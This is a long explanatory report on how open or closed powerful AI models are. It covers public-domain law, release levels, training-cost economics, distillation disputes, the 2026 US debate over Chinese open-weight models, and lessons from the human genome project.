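# Keeping powerful AI in the public domain: what developers, outside experts and governments can do

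## What it means for AI to be in the public domain

In law, the public domain is the body of material that no one holds exclusive rights over. In everyday speech, the phrase is used more loosely for any technology that everyone may use. Both meanings matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because private companies build most of the powerful models. The company that trains a model, called its developer, is the first to decide who may use it. A developer can publish a model for anyone to copy, sell it as an online service, restrict it to a short list of approved customers, or keep it in-house. Each choice gives the public a different level of access, and people who argue about "open" AI often have different levels in mind.

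### The legal sense and the everyday sense

In *Scoping Study on Copyright and Related Rights and the Public Domain*, a report for the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, Dusollier (2011) gives the traditional legal definition of the public domain as whatever copyright does not protect or no longer protects. She leaves patents and trademarks aside. Black's Law Dictionary, as quoted by the heritage website Asia InCH, includes them, along with trade secrets whose owners have lost their rights. COMMUNIA's *A Positive Agenda for the Public Domain*, a campaigners' policy paper, adds the condition that people must be able to access the material freely as well as reuse it.

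Dusollier distinguishes the right to use a work from access to it. She points out that anyone may reprint Cervantes without permission, yet bookshops charge for copies, and that a lost Mozart symphony would belong to the public domain without enriching it, because no one would have access to it.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright probably does not cover weights, because an automated process produces them and the law requires a human author. Even with a human author, weights look more like a working procedure, which copyright does not protect, than a piece of expression. If this is right, the weights of a secret model are outside copyright even though they are on servers that no outsider can reach.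 However, *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) calls it an open question whether the trainers' choices of data and algorithms amount to authorship. It adds that weights might count as a compressed copy of the training data, or as a work derived from it. In that case, the owners of the data could have rights in the model, and a developer that gave up all its own claims could not promise that the model was free of other people's.

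With the law this uncertain, most of the dispute is about the everyday sense of "public domain", in which "free" has at least two meanings. A model can be free of charge but privately controlled. ChatGPT has a free tier, but OpenAI holds the weights, writes the rules and can close an account. Henderson and Lemley recount that in January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group promoting him. The developer had no copy of the model to keep using, because the weights never left OpenAI.

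A model can also be free to copy but too expensive to run. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its V4 model as a download under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running it, the file takes up about 960 gigabytes, and one workable setup uses eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, the processors that large models run on. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of eight such GPUs in early 2025 at about $256,000, not including servers, energy and staff. For Kimi K3, a still larger download, the developer Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more processors for serious use, according to Northflank, a cloud company that sells hosting for the model.

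Few people will buy that hardware, but they can rent it or pay one of several companies to run the model for them, so cost does not exclude them entirely. Solaiman and colleagues describe the remaining gap as the difference between an available model and an accessible one. The gap depends on hardware, money, the skill needed to use the software, and whether the model works in the user's language.

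### The parts of an AI system

"The model" is shorthand for several things that a developer can keep or give away separately. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, describes them as a stack, with compute, data and models at the core and applications on top. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity. To train a model, the developer runs code that processes a very large amount of data and gradually adjusts the model's weights until its outputs improve. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and every request uses more compute. The finished service wraps the weights in a web page or app, with user accounts and usually content filters. Solaiman and colleagues observe that these filters can mislead outside testers, who cannot tell the model's behaviour from the filter's if they see only the interface.

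How much a person can do with an AI system depends on which parts they have. With the weights, they can run a model and retrain it for a new purpose. To find out why it behaves as it does, or to rebuild it from scratch, a researcher also wants the data and code. None of this is much use without compute, the only part that nobody can copy. *Public AI* argues that public projects will find it easier to become independent in data and models than in compute, because a small group of companies holds most of the leading models and also the chips and cloud systems they run on.

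### From full release to restricted access

The usual way of describing the choices between open and closed release comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Solaiman arranged the release methods of systems announced between 2018 and 2022 on a six-level scale.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
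| Staged | Larger versions as time passes | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| API | Use from inside other software, sometimes with adjustments | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, with some other parts held back | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every part, with documentation | BLOOM |

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Solaiman argues that the further down the table a system is, the better outsiders can audit and study it, but the less control its developer has over the risks.

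Four levels of openness come up often. Open-source AI is a model whose developer releases the weights, the code and enough information about the data for others to study, change and share it freely, though people still argue over the exact standard. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer releases the code or information about the data. A closed model is available only through the developer's service or a licensed host, often for a fee. Restricted access limits that service to people or organisations that the developer or a government has approved.

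Releases don't always fit at a single point on the line. In a staged release, a developer makes a model more open over time. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, moving it from one end of the line towards the other. DeepSeek V4 is at two points on the line because it is available both as a download and through a paid API. A developer can also screen the people who download a model, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because anyone who receives the weights can pass them on. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

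She also found that, up to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open and larger ones closed. Size no longer separates the two, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters and its weights are public. How far open models trail the best closed ones is a separate question.

### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can shut people out. A loaf of bread is both rival and excludable. Street lighting is a public good because it is neither. A subscription television channel is a club good because it is excludable but not rival.

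Weights are non-rival, because downloading a copy leaves the original file unchanged. They are excludable only while the developer keeps them secret. After publication, a licence may forbid certain uses, but nothing physically stops a person who has the file from ignoring it. Compute is rival, since a chip fully occupied by one person's request cannot take another's, and excludable, since its owner can turn customers away or price them out. A shortage of GPUs makes this worse, and Solaiman and colleagues note that it skews who can get them. Publishing weights therefore turns them from a club good into something close to a public good, but compute remains a private good. A hosted service combines weights and compute, which is why even free services tend to limit each person's use.

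Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, call language models "quasi-public goods" because of this mixture. In their theory a developer goes on excluding people until the extra profit today equals what it loses in future users, technical progress and reputation. It leaves out the benefits to everyone else, so it excludes more than would be best for society. To measure how public a model is, they propose a Public Goods Index:

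PGI = αC_q + βC_E + γC_X

The three multipliers add up to one, and each is a third in the published ranking. C_q measures non-rivalry and equals q\*/(q\* + Q), where Q is the number of users and q\* is the number at which the service becomes congested, so a service at that point gets 0.5. C_E measures openness and equals one minus the degree of exclusion. C_X is the benefits to third parties minus the harms to them, divided by the sum of the two. Llama, Meta's open-weight family, ranks first at 0.767, followed by Alibaba's open-weight Qwen at 0.633, Claude at 0.537, Gemini at 0.520 and ChatGPT at 0.383.

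The index records whether people are permitted to use a model reasonably well, but records whether they can afford to use it poorly. It scores a proprietary licence 0, a restricted one 0.5 and an open one 1, and anyone can check those scores against the documents. Llama and Qwen both receive full marks for economic access because they are "free-to-run", yet Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the GPUs for the largest Llama 3.1 model cost $200,000 or more.

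The non-rivalry scores are worse. In the actual ranking, Zhang and Zhang average a score for user load with one for capacity, and four of the five capacity scores are assumptions. For the two open-weight models, they count downloads as load, although one person's download doesn't limit anyone else's use. Qwen, with 40 million downloads, gets 0.30 for non-rivalry, and Llama, with 5.1 million, gets 1.00. If Qwen also got 1.00, it would rank first overall, at 0.87. The paper also attributes Llama's lead to its benefits for third parties, but Qwen scores slightly higher on those in the paper's own table. Zhang and Zhang tested the ranking by varying the multipliers and report that the open-weight models kept the top two places in over 95% of trials, but they did not vary the doubtful inputs.

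They apply the same index to OpenAI's models and find that the score fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 to 0.37 for GPT-4. The decline is believable, since anyone can download GPT-2 and GPT-4 is closed, but the exact scores are less reliable. The index also doesn't cover who governs a model, although *Public AI* treats democratic control as one of the things that make AI public. The definition of "public AI" is in dispute.

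### Why people want wide access, and why others want limits

The first argument for wide access is that a few companies hold too much power over AI. Solaiman warns that the few companies with enough data, chips and customers to build the strongest systems also set the direction of the field, and that their products spread one region's values to users everywhere. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argued in 2024 that this concentration is itself a fundamental risk of AI, and that safety debates tend to overlook it. Wide access also helps competition, because a small firm that can't afford to train a large model can often afford to adapt a published one. Researchers with the weights can look for bias and security flaws without asking the developer. Wide access also offers countries and communities independence. A government that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever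 a foreign supplier decides. More than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM in the open, and it works in 46 languages. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, uses open-source technology to keep its language and knowledge under its own control.

People who want limits on releasing model weights point out that anyone who runs a model on private machines can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see how they use it. Some website owners altered open image models to produce sexual images of people without their consent, and San Francisco's City Attorney sued them in 2024. A developer can close a user's account on a hosted service but can't withdraw weights that have already spread. When copies of Meta's first Llama model spread online in 2023, the company sent takedown notices to the sites hosting them and, Henderson and Lemley report, eventually gave up. If researchers find a year after a release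 that the model gives real help with something far more dangerous than fake images, nobody can recall it, and a very small number of malicious users is enough to do the damage. Limits wouldn't prevent all misuse, since attackers can also get harmful results out of models that they can only query.

### Who decides

Developers are the first to decide how to release an AI system. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that release was largely up to the organisations building the systems, with no standards body to decide what counts as a responsible release. Their decision is also the hardest to undo if they choose openness.

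Much of what governments do is set conditions around the developer's choice. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a developer that licenses a generative system to others must require them to keep the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled that ability. The European Union's AI Act eases some duties for open-source models. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration raised the stronger possibility of an agency reviewing and approving a model's licence before the developer releases the weights.

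Outside experts, meaning the researchers, auditors, lawyers and officials who do not work for the developer, mostly advise. OpenAI studied GPT-2's risks with external partners during the staged release, but OpenAI made the release decisions. Outside experts' influence often depends on publicity. Midjourney, the image-generation company, once had a clause in its terms threatening to "come find" users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Researchers who were testing whether image models infringed copyright complained publicly that the clause would deter such work, and Midjourney removed it.

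## Working out why companies open or close their models

A developer's business interests affect how much of its technology the public gets. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up its easiest way to earn back what it spent on training. Some companies publish them anyway, usually because they earn their money elsewhere or have few sales to lose.

### How a developer earns back the cost of training

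Training is a fixed cost. The developer pays it before anyone uses the model, and it stays the same however many people use it later. Inference, which means running the model, is a variable cost that rises with every request. Developers usually charge by the million tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models process. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

The following numbers are illustrative. A developer spends $500 million on training. Each million tokens costs $1 to run, and the developer charges $5, which leaves $4 to put towards the training bill. If F is the cost of training, p the price and c the running cost, the developer breaks even once it has sold this many million-token lots:

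N = F / (p − c)

Here that is $500 million divided by $4, or 125 million lots of a million tokens, which makes 125 trillion tokens. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models, handles more than 20 trillion tokens a week, according to Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's essay. The developer would have to sell about as many tokens as OpenRouter handles in six weeks.

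Now suppose the developer publishes the weights. Any company with enough GPUs can download them and sell access to the same model. These companies didn't pay to train it, so they profit at any price above $1. If one charges $3, another can take its customers by charging $2, and the price keeps falling towards the running cost. The original developer has to match that price or lose customers.

| Price per million tokens | Left after running costs | Tokens the developer must sell to recover $500 million |
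|---|---|---|
| $5 | $4 | 125 trillion |
| $2 | $1 | 500 trillion |
| $1.10 | $0.10 | 5,000 trillion |
| $1 | Nothing | It never recovers the money |

At $1.10, the developer would need nearly five years of OpenRouter's entire traffic, and it would be sharing the customers with the other hosts.

The example leaves out a lot. Closed developers also pay for staff, failed experiments and free users, and they may have only months before a better model replaces theirs. An open developer may run its own model more cheaply than other hosts can, or earn some money before those hosts have set it up. A closed developer can charge $5 only while customers can't get something nearly as good for less, so other companies' open models also reduce its income.

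Still, heavy use sometimes earns the developer nothing. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers for customer support. One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the food-delivery company DoorDash both told congressional investigators that they had paid no Chinese model developer.

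Customers are better off with the low price. At $5, someone who would pay $3 for a million tokens goes without, although serving them would cost only $1. The defence of closed models is that somebody has to pay for training first. If investors expect the price to fall to $1, they have no reason to put up the $500 million, and there is no model to share. Wide release therefore depends on finding someone who will pay for training without charging for use.

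### Who gains from giving a model away

Some companies that might open their models sell complements, which are products that people use together, like printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, people buy more ink. In the same way, a company that sells a complement to AI models can profit from making the models free. The August 2025 Hindustan Times article *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* compares this to Google's Android. Google gives away the phone software and earns money from the search engine and other products that come with it. According to the article, open developers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on models and earning nothing directly from them.

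Chips are the clearest complement, because every model needs processors to run on. A few closed developers buying in bulk can bargain hard or design their own chips, while thousands of companies running downloaded models give Nvidia more customers with less bargaining power. Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. In September 2026 it also confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open models, for $12.93 billion (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). The purchase fits the complement explanation well, since a busy library of free models helps sell chips. Nvidia has promised to leave the site open, but it would also profit from steering users towards models that run best on its own processors.

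Meta is a harder case. It earns its money from advertising. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that publishing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue, as it would a closed developer's, because Meta did not sell access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed technology, after years of building apps under Apple's rules. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In spring 2026, longform.social mentioned reports that Meta's next model would be closed and available only through an API. Meta launched that model, Muse Spark, in April. In August it changed course again and released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models.

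Meta was an advertising company throughout, so the complement explanation can't account for these changes by itself. How its models compared with competitors' may explain more. A company whose model is behind the leaders can't charge much for it. Suppose the developer in the example has a second-rate model and could sell only 10 trillion tokens at $2. It would make $10 million towards a $500 million bill. It gives up very little by publishing the weights, and it may get attention, recruits and outside programmers who improve its software. Publishing also hurts the leader. If the free model forces the leader to cut its price from $5 to $2, it has to sell four times as many tokens to break even. On this view, Meta published Llama while it was catching up and kept Muse Spark closed once it thought it had a model that people would pay for. Muse Glimmer fits this explanation less well, although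 a company can keep one model closed and publish another. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss alongside its closed ones.

Chinese developers have had the same reasons to publish, along with encouragement from their government. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives five explanations that reinforce one another, including cheaper training, international prestige and the chance to damage the revenue of American closed developers. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the *Hindustan Times* that China was also supporting open-source projects as a fallback in case the United States cut off its technology. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, connects open models to manufacturing, which China's AI policy aims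 to make more productive. If cheap models make Chinese factories more competitive, the state can gain even when the developer doesn't.

The fullest official American account is a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). The committees found that the leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses, and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute helped them to bear those losses. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite researchers at a state academy who described a plan to combine cheap exports with lasting dependence on Chinese technology. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the approach of giving away the weights and then selling the products around them to the way the Chinese company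 Huawei sold telecoms equipment abroad.

Such documents are good evidence of what Chinese officials want, but weaker evidence of why a private company such as Moonshot AI published a particular model, because a company trying to catch up would have done the same without instruction. The committees also say that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A government trying to profit from dependence would do this, but so would companies that had caught up and wanted to be paid. In either case, people who rely on these models may have to pay for the next version.

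### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can save much of the expense of working out how to produce good answers. Suppose distillation lets a rival build a model almost as good as the $500 million one for $50 million. If both companies charge $2 per million tokens and pay $1 in running costs, the rival breaks even after 50 trillion tokens and the original developer after 500 trillion.

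This gives developers a reason to keep their weights secret. A rival that has the weights can generate as many answers as it likes on its own machines, where the developer can't monitor it. It can also see the probability the model gave each candidate for the next token, which teaches a student model more than the chosen token alone does. But secrecy doesn't prevent distillation, because the developer still sells the outputs a distiller needs through its API. The developer can only make distillation harder, for example by limiting the number of requests, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, checking who its customers are or refusing service to whole countries. The fear of distillation therefore affects ordinary customers of closed models as well as people who want the weights.

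OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported distillation that broke their terms of service, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In an earlier report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China judged it "highly likely" that the company had used unlawful distillation. The two House committees went further in November 2026, finding that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models.

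Defenders of distillation reply that it is ordinary practice. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic's own post calls the technique widely used and legitimate. The House committees recommend giving American open-weight developers "lawful access" to leading American models for training. Uren (2026), in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, describes this as a possible framework for domestic distillation and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against it. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether a company may distil a competitor's model without permission, rather than about the technique itself.

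Developers have less legal protection against distillation than the word "theft" implies. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects a model's weights or its outputs. If they are right, a distiller who lies to get an account has broken a contract and perhaps committed fraud, but has not infringed copyright. According to PixelMind AI, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill, would direct the government to identify and sanction foreign companies that copy American models in this way.

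It is also unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. The number of suspicious exchanges is evidence of a large effort to collect outputs, but not of how much those outputs improved the resulting model. American and Chinese developers hold the best records, and they have opposing commercial interests in the answer. Kotasthane and his co-authors attribute China's low training costs to more efficient designs as well as to distillation. If efficient design accounts for most of the saving, stopping distillation will do little to protect American developers' prices.

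### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, shortly after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which did better than leading American models on some benchmarks, the US government began to consider limits on Chinese open models. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *China blows past America on AI* (2026), described the White House and Congress as weighing several proposals to ban or severely limit such models. On 21 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the administration would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and that it had the power to sanction them, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. The next day, more than 200 startups calling themselves the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration to oppose an outright ban. They argued that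 a ban would weaken American startups and leave the largest AI companies with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

The larger companies followed on 24 July with an open letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives in full. Its signatories ask policymakers to help startups and researchers get more compute, invest public money in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask the government not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation, and to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures.

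The letter's argument is mostly about competition. The signatories claim that open weights let organisations avoid paying the highest prices for every task and avoid depending on a single provider. They admit that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they believe defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the letter never mentions China. The signatories also don't promise to release any models, so a company could sign without changing what it does.

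Twenty-five companies signed on the first day. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI added its name within four days. By 3 August the list had more than 270 names, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. The last column of this table is an inference from what each company sells.

| Company | Position on the letter | Main business | What it stood to gain |
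|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed on the first day | Chips | More organisations that need processors |
| Microsoft | Signed on the first day | Cloud and software | Cloud customers whichever model they choose |
| Meta | Signed on the first day | Advertising | Freedom to publish models and build on other people's |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI | On the list by 3 August | Hosting open models | A supply of models that other companies paid to train |
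| DoorDash | On the list by 3 August | Food delivery | Continued use of cheap models |
| OpenAI | Signed within four days | Closed models, with some open ones | Goodwill, at no cost to its closed business |
| Google | On the list by 3 August | Advertising, cloud, open and closed models | Cloud customers, and room to go on publishing its open models |
| Anthropic | Not on the list at 3 August | Closed models | Higher prices if the government limited cheap substitutes |

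The hosting companies in the table are the rival hosts from the cost example, and they benefit from the price competition that makes training hard to pay for. Chipmakers that compete with Nvidia, including AMD and Intel, also signed. DoorDash was using Chinese models when it signed, and the House committees wrote to it about those models on 31 July.

OpenAI and Google had complained about distillation, but they could sign the letter because it treats unlawful extraction as a separate problem. Fortune (2026) asked whether the leading companies' support for keeping Chinese models available was genuine. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought more models and more usage were good, and that he had not joined talks with the administration about a ban. His statement is consistent with OpenAI's refusal to publish its strongest models.

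Anthropic had the most obvious commercial reason to stay out. It sells access to closed models, it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, and investors would want to know that it could maintain its prices against cheap competition. In its post on distillation, it had also argued that models built by illicit distillation may lack the safeguards of the originals, and that publishing them as open weights multiplies the danger because their capabilities then spread beyond any government's control. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* complains that leaders of closed developers criticise their more open competitors as inherently risky. Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason to check its argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and Nvidia has as much to gain from the opposite conclusion.

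The government did not settle the matter that summer. Private companies could still lawfully use Chinese models, as Slashdot noted in an extract from CNBC's reporting. In October, an order banning DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies became public. In November, the House committees asked for a wider ban on all Chinese-developed models in federal systems, contract work and the sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. They also proposed a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public compute, shared testing and government contracts to guarantee some demand. This proposal overlaps with what the letter's signatories had asked for.

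### What buyers use and what they pay

The November report is the most detailed account of why American companies choose Chinese models. The committees spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to Uren's summary, all three chose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and found the Chinese ones competitive on all four. Airbnb complained that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Anysphere built its own programming model, Composer 2, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

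The committees warn that this use will turn into dependence, but their own evidence is mixed. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, although it could switch away from most of the others more easily. The Singaporean bank OCBC has built about 30 internal tools on a mix of open models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and deliberately avoids relying on any one of them. If a Chinese developer stopped publishing its weights, companies that had already downloaded them would lose only later improvements. Two Republican chairmen who want restrictions wrote the report, and they chose three companies they already knew were using Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report calls the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The cases explain why some companies adopt these models,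 but they aren't evidence of how many do.

Nearly everyone relies on OpenRouter's data for that. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, relays CNBC's finding that Chinese models handled 4.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first half of 2025, at least 30% in every week from February 2026, and 46% in the peak week up to July. The House committees, using a different measure, report that 60% of the tokens American users requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure is higher partly because it includes open models from other countries.

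OpenRouter's customers are unusual in wanting to switch between models, and Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that they are disproportionately independent developers. The data leaves out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes open models look more popular than they are. It also leaves out companies that run Qwen on their own servers, which makes open models look less popular, and the committees warn that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Nobody knows which omission is larger. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts the Chinese share of "global AI workloads" at 30% at the end of 2025, but no public count covers private servers and direct contracts worldwide. He also cites 700 million downloads of Qwen models, but one user can download many files without running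 any of them.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated a roughly 80% chance that a startup pitching to investors with open-weight models was using a Chinese one, according to the newsletter Memorandum. The popular claim that 80% of American startups use Chinese models comes from this estimate, which did not cover startups that build on closed models.

The price gap is large on every measure, but its size depends on which models are compared. OpenRouter's data team told CNBC that Chinese open models typically cost 60% to 90% less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models, so the flagships cost two and a half to ten times as much. The committees found gaps of up to 30 times. Sinolytics compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8 at $25, about 89 times as much. V4 Flash is the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models,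 so this compares a budget model with an expensive one. A cheaper model may also need more tokens or more attempts to finish the same job. The committees did not estimate what it costs a company to run open weights on its own machines, where it pays for chips and engineers instead of tokens.

With prices this far apart, open models can process a large share of tokens but earn only a small share of the revenue. If they handled 60% of tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would take about 13% of the revenue. Closed developers would still collect most of the income that pays for training.

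Open models are used less than their prices alone would suggest. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens in OpenRouter data, although they cost six times as much on average. Open models usually caught up with the performance of the closed leaders within months. Nagle and Yue estimated that buyers across the whole market could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching wherever an open model was both cheaper and better on the study's measures. They suggest that buyers stay with closed models because switching takes work, they trust familiar brands or they don't know how good the alternatives are.

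Some of those buyers may have had better reasons. Benchmarks don't measure customer support, legal guarantees or how reliably a model does one company's particular work, and a buyer who pays extra for these isn't making a mistake. The $25 billion estimate also extrapolates from OpenRouter's unusual customers to everyone else. By August 2026, American traffic on OpenRouter had moved heavily towards open models, so at least some users had overcome whatever was holding them back.

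American companies now also have a political reason to hesitate to use Chinese models. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August, develops the Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to make the change.

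## Learning from technologies that were made public before

A company that publishes its AI models for business reasons can stop when those reasons no longer hold. In four earlier cases, people who weren't making the usual commercial calculation influenced how open a technology became. Research funders opened the human genome, US antitrust officials opened Bell Labs' patents, and a physics laboratory gave away the World Wide Web. Protesting scientists won a partial release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Economists have studied the genome and Bell cases closely because they can compare technology that became free with similar technology that stayed restricted. The evidence on the Web and AlphaFold is thinner.

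### The human genome

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, and sequencing it means working out the order of its chemical letters. Two groups held parts of the human sequence. The Human Genome Project, funded by governments and charities, began in 1990. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, formed in 1998 and planned to finish sequencing the genome in three years.

The pressure for public access came from inside the publicly funded Human Genome Project. John Sulston and Robert Waterston had worked on the genome of a small worm, in a research community that shared its data daily. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the policy, daily sharing began as a practical way to check quality and coordinate laboratories, and fears about gene patents gave it a second purpose. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda and agreed to put raw sequences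 on the internet immediately and not to seek patents, as *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* recounts. The rule, which became known as the Bermuda Principles, gave laboratories 24 hours to post what they had sequenced.

Some groups worried that their governments or institutions would not accept this. But the groups had little choice, because the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. A laboratory that withheld its data could expect difficulty at its next grant review.

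Celera used a contract instead. When it published an incomplete draft of the genome in 2001, anyone could look at the data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Customers paid these prices because they didn't want to wait for the public project, which everybody knew would sequence the same genes by 2003.

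Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this to measure how a temporary restriction affects later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had been sequenced only by Celera in 2001. She counted the scientific papers on each gene, the links researchers had found between the gene and a human trait or disease, and the diagnostic tests that used it. Her estimates control for each gene's earlier popularity and its position in the genome. The last column of the table shows them as a share of the average for all genes.

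| Outcome | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Estimated loss after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 12% |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 28% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22% |

The controls matter because the public project first sequenced genes that doctors already cared about, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. Celera's genes were less promising to begin with, so the raw gap between the two sets of genes exaggerates the harm.

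Williams used two further tests to deal with this problem. In one, she followed the same gene over time. While Celera's terms applied, a gene attracted 0.11 fewer papers a year, a drop equal to about 45% of the average, and the number of papers rose in the first year after the gene became free. In the other, she compared Celera genes with each other. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the earlier literature did not predict which group a gene would fall into. Researchers found links to traits sooner for the genes freed in 2002, and the 2003 group remained behind for years. Her results fit a simple model in which one extra year of restriction leads to the loss of one year of research that researchers never make up.

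She summarises the effect as a reduction of 20 to 30%. That fits her results for trait links and tests, but her estimates for papers range from 12% to 45% depending on the method. She also cautions that scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, which would make the total loss smaller. She adds that Celera's entry may have done some good, since the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 after the company announced its plans.

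In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) later asked the same question about patents and got a different answer. On average, gene patents had no measurable effect on later research or on diagnostic tests. Sampat and Williams compared genes in patent applications that the US patent office had granted with genes in applications it had rejected. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so a gene's chance of being patented depended partly on which examiner reviewed the application.

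Both findings can be right, because a patent and Celera's contract restrict different things. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, so a scientist could read a patented gene sequence, work on it and often ignore the patent, since owners seldom sued academics. Celera controlled the data itself, and nobody could use it without accepting the company's terms. Celera allowed academics to do non-commercial research with the data and publish the results, but even they were unsure what they had agreed to. One told Williams that she didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

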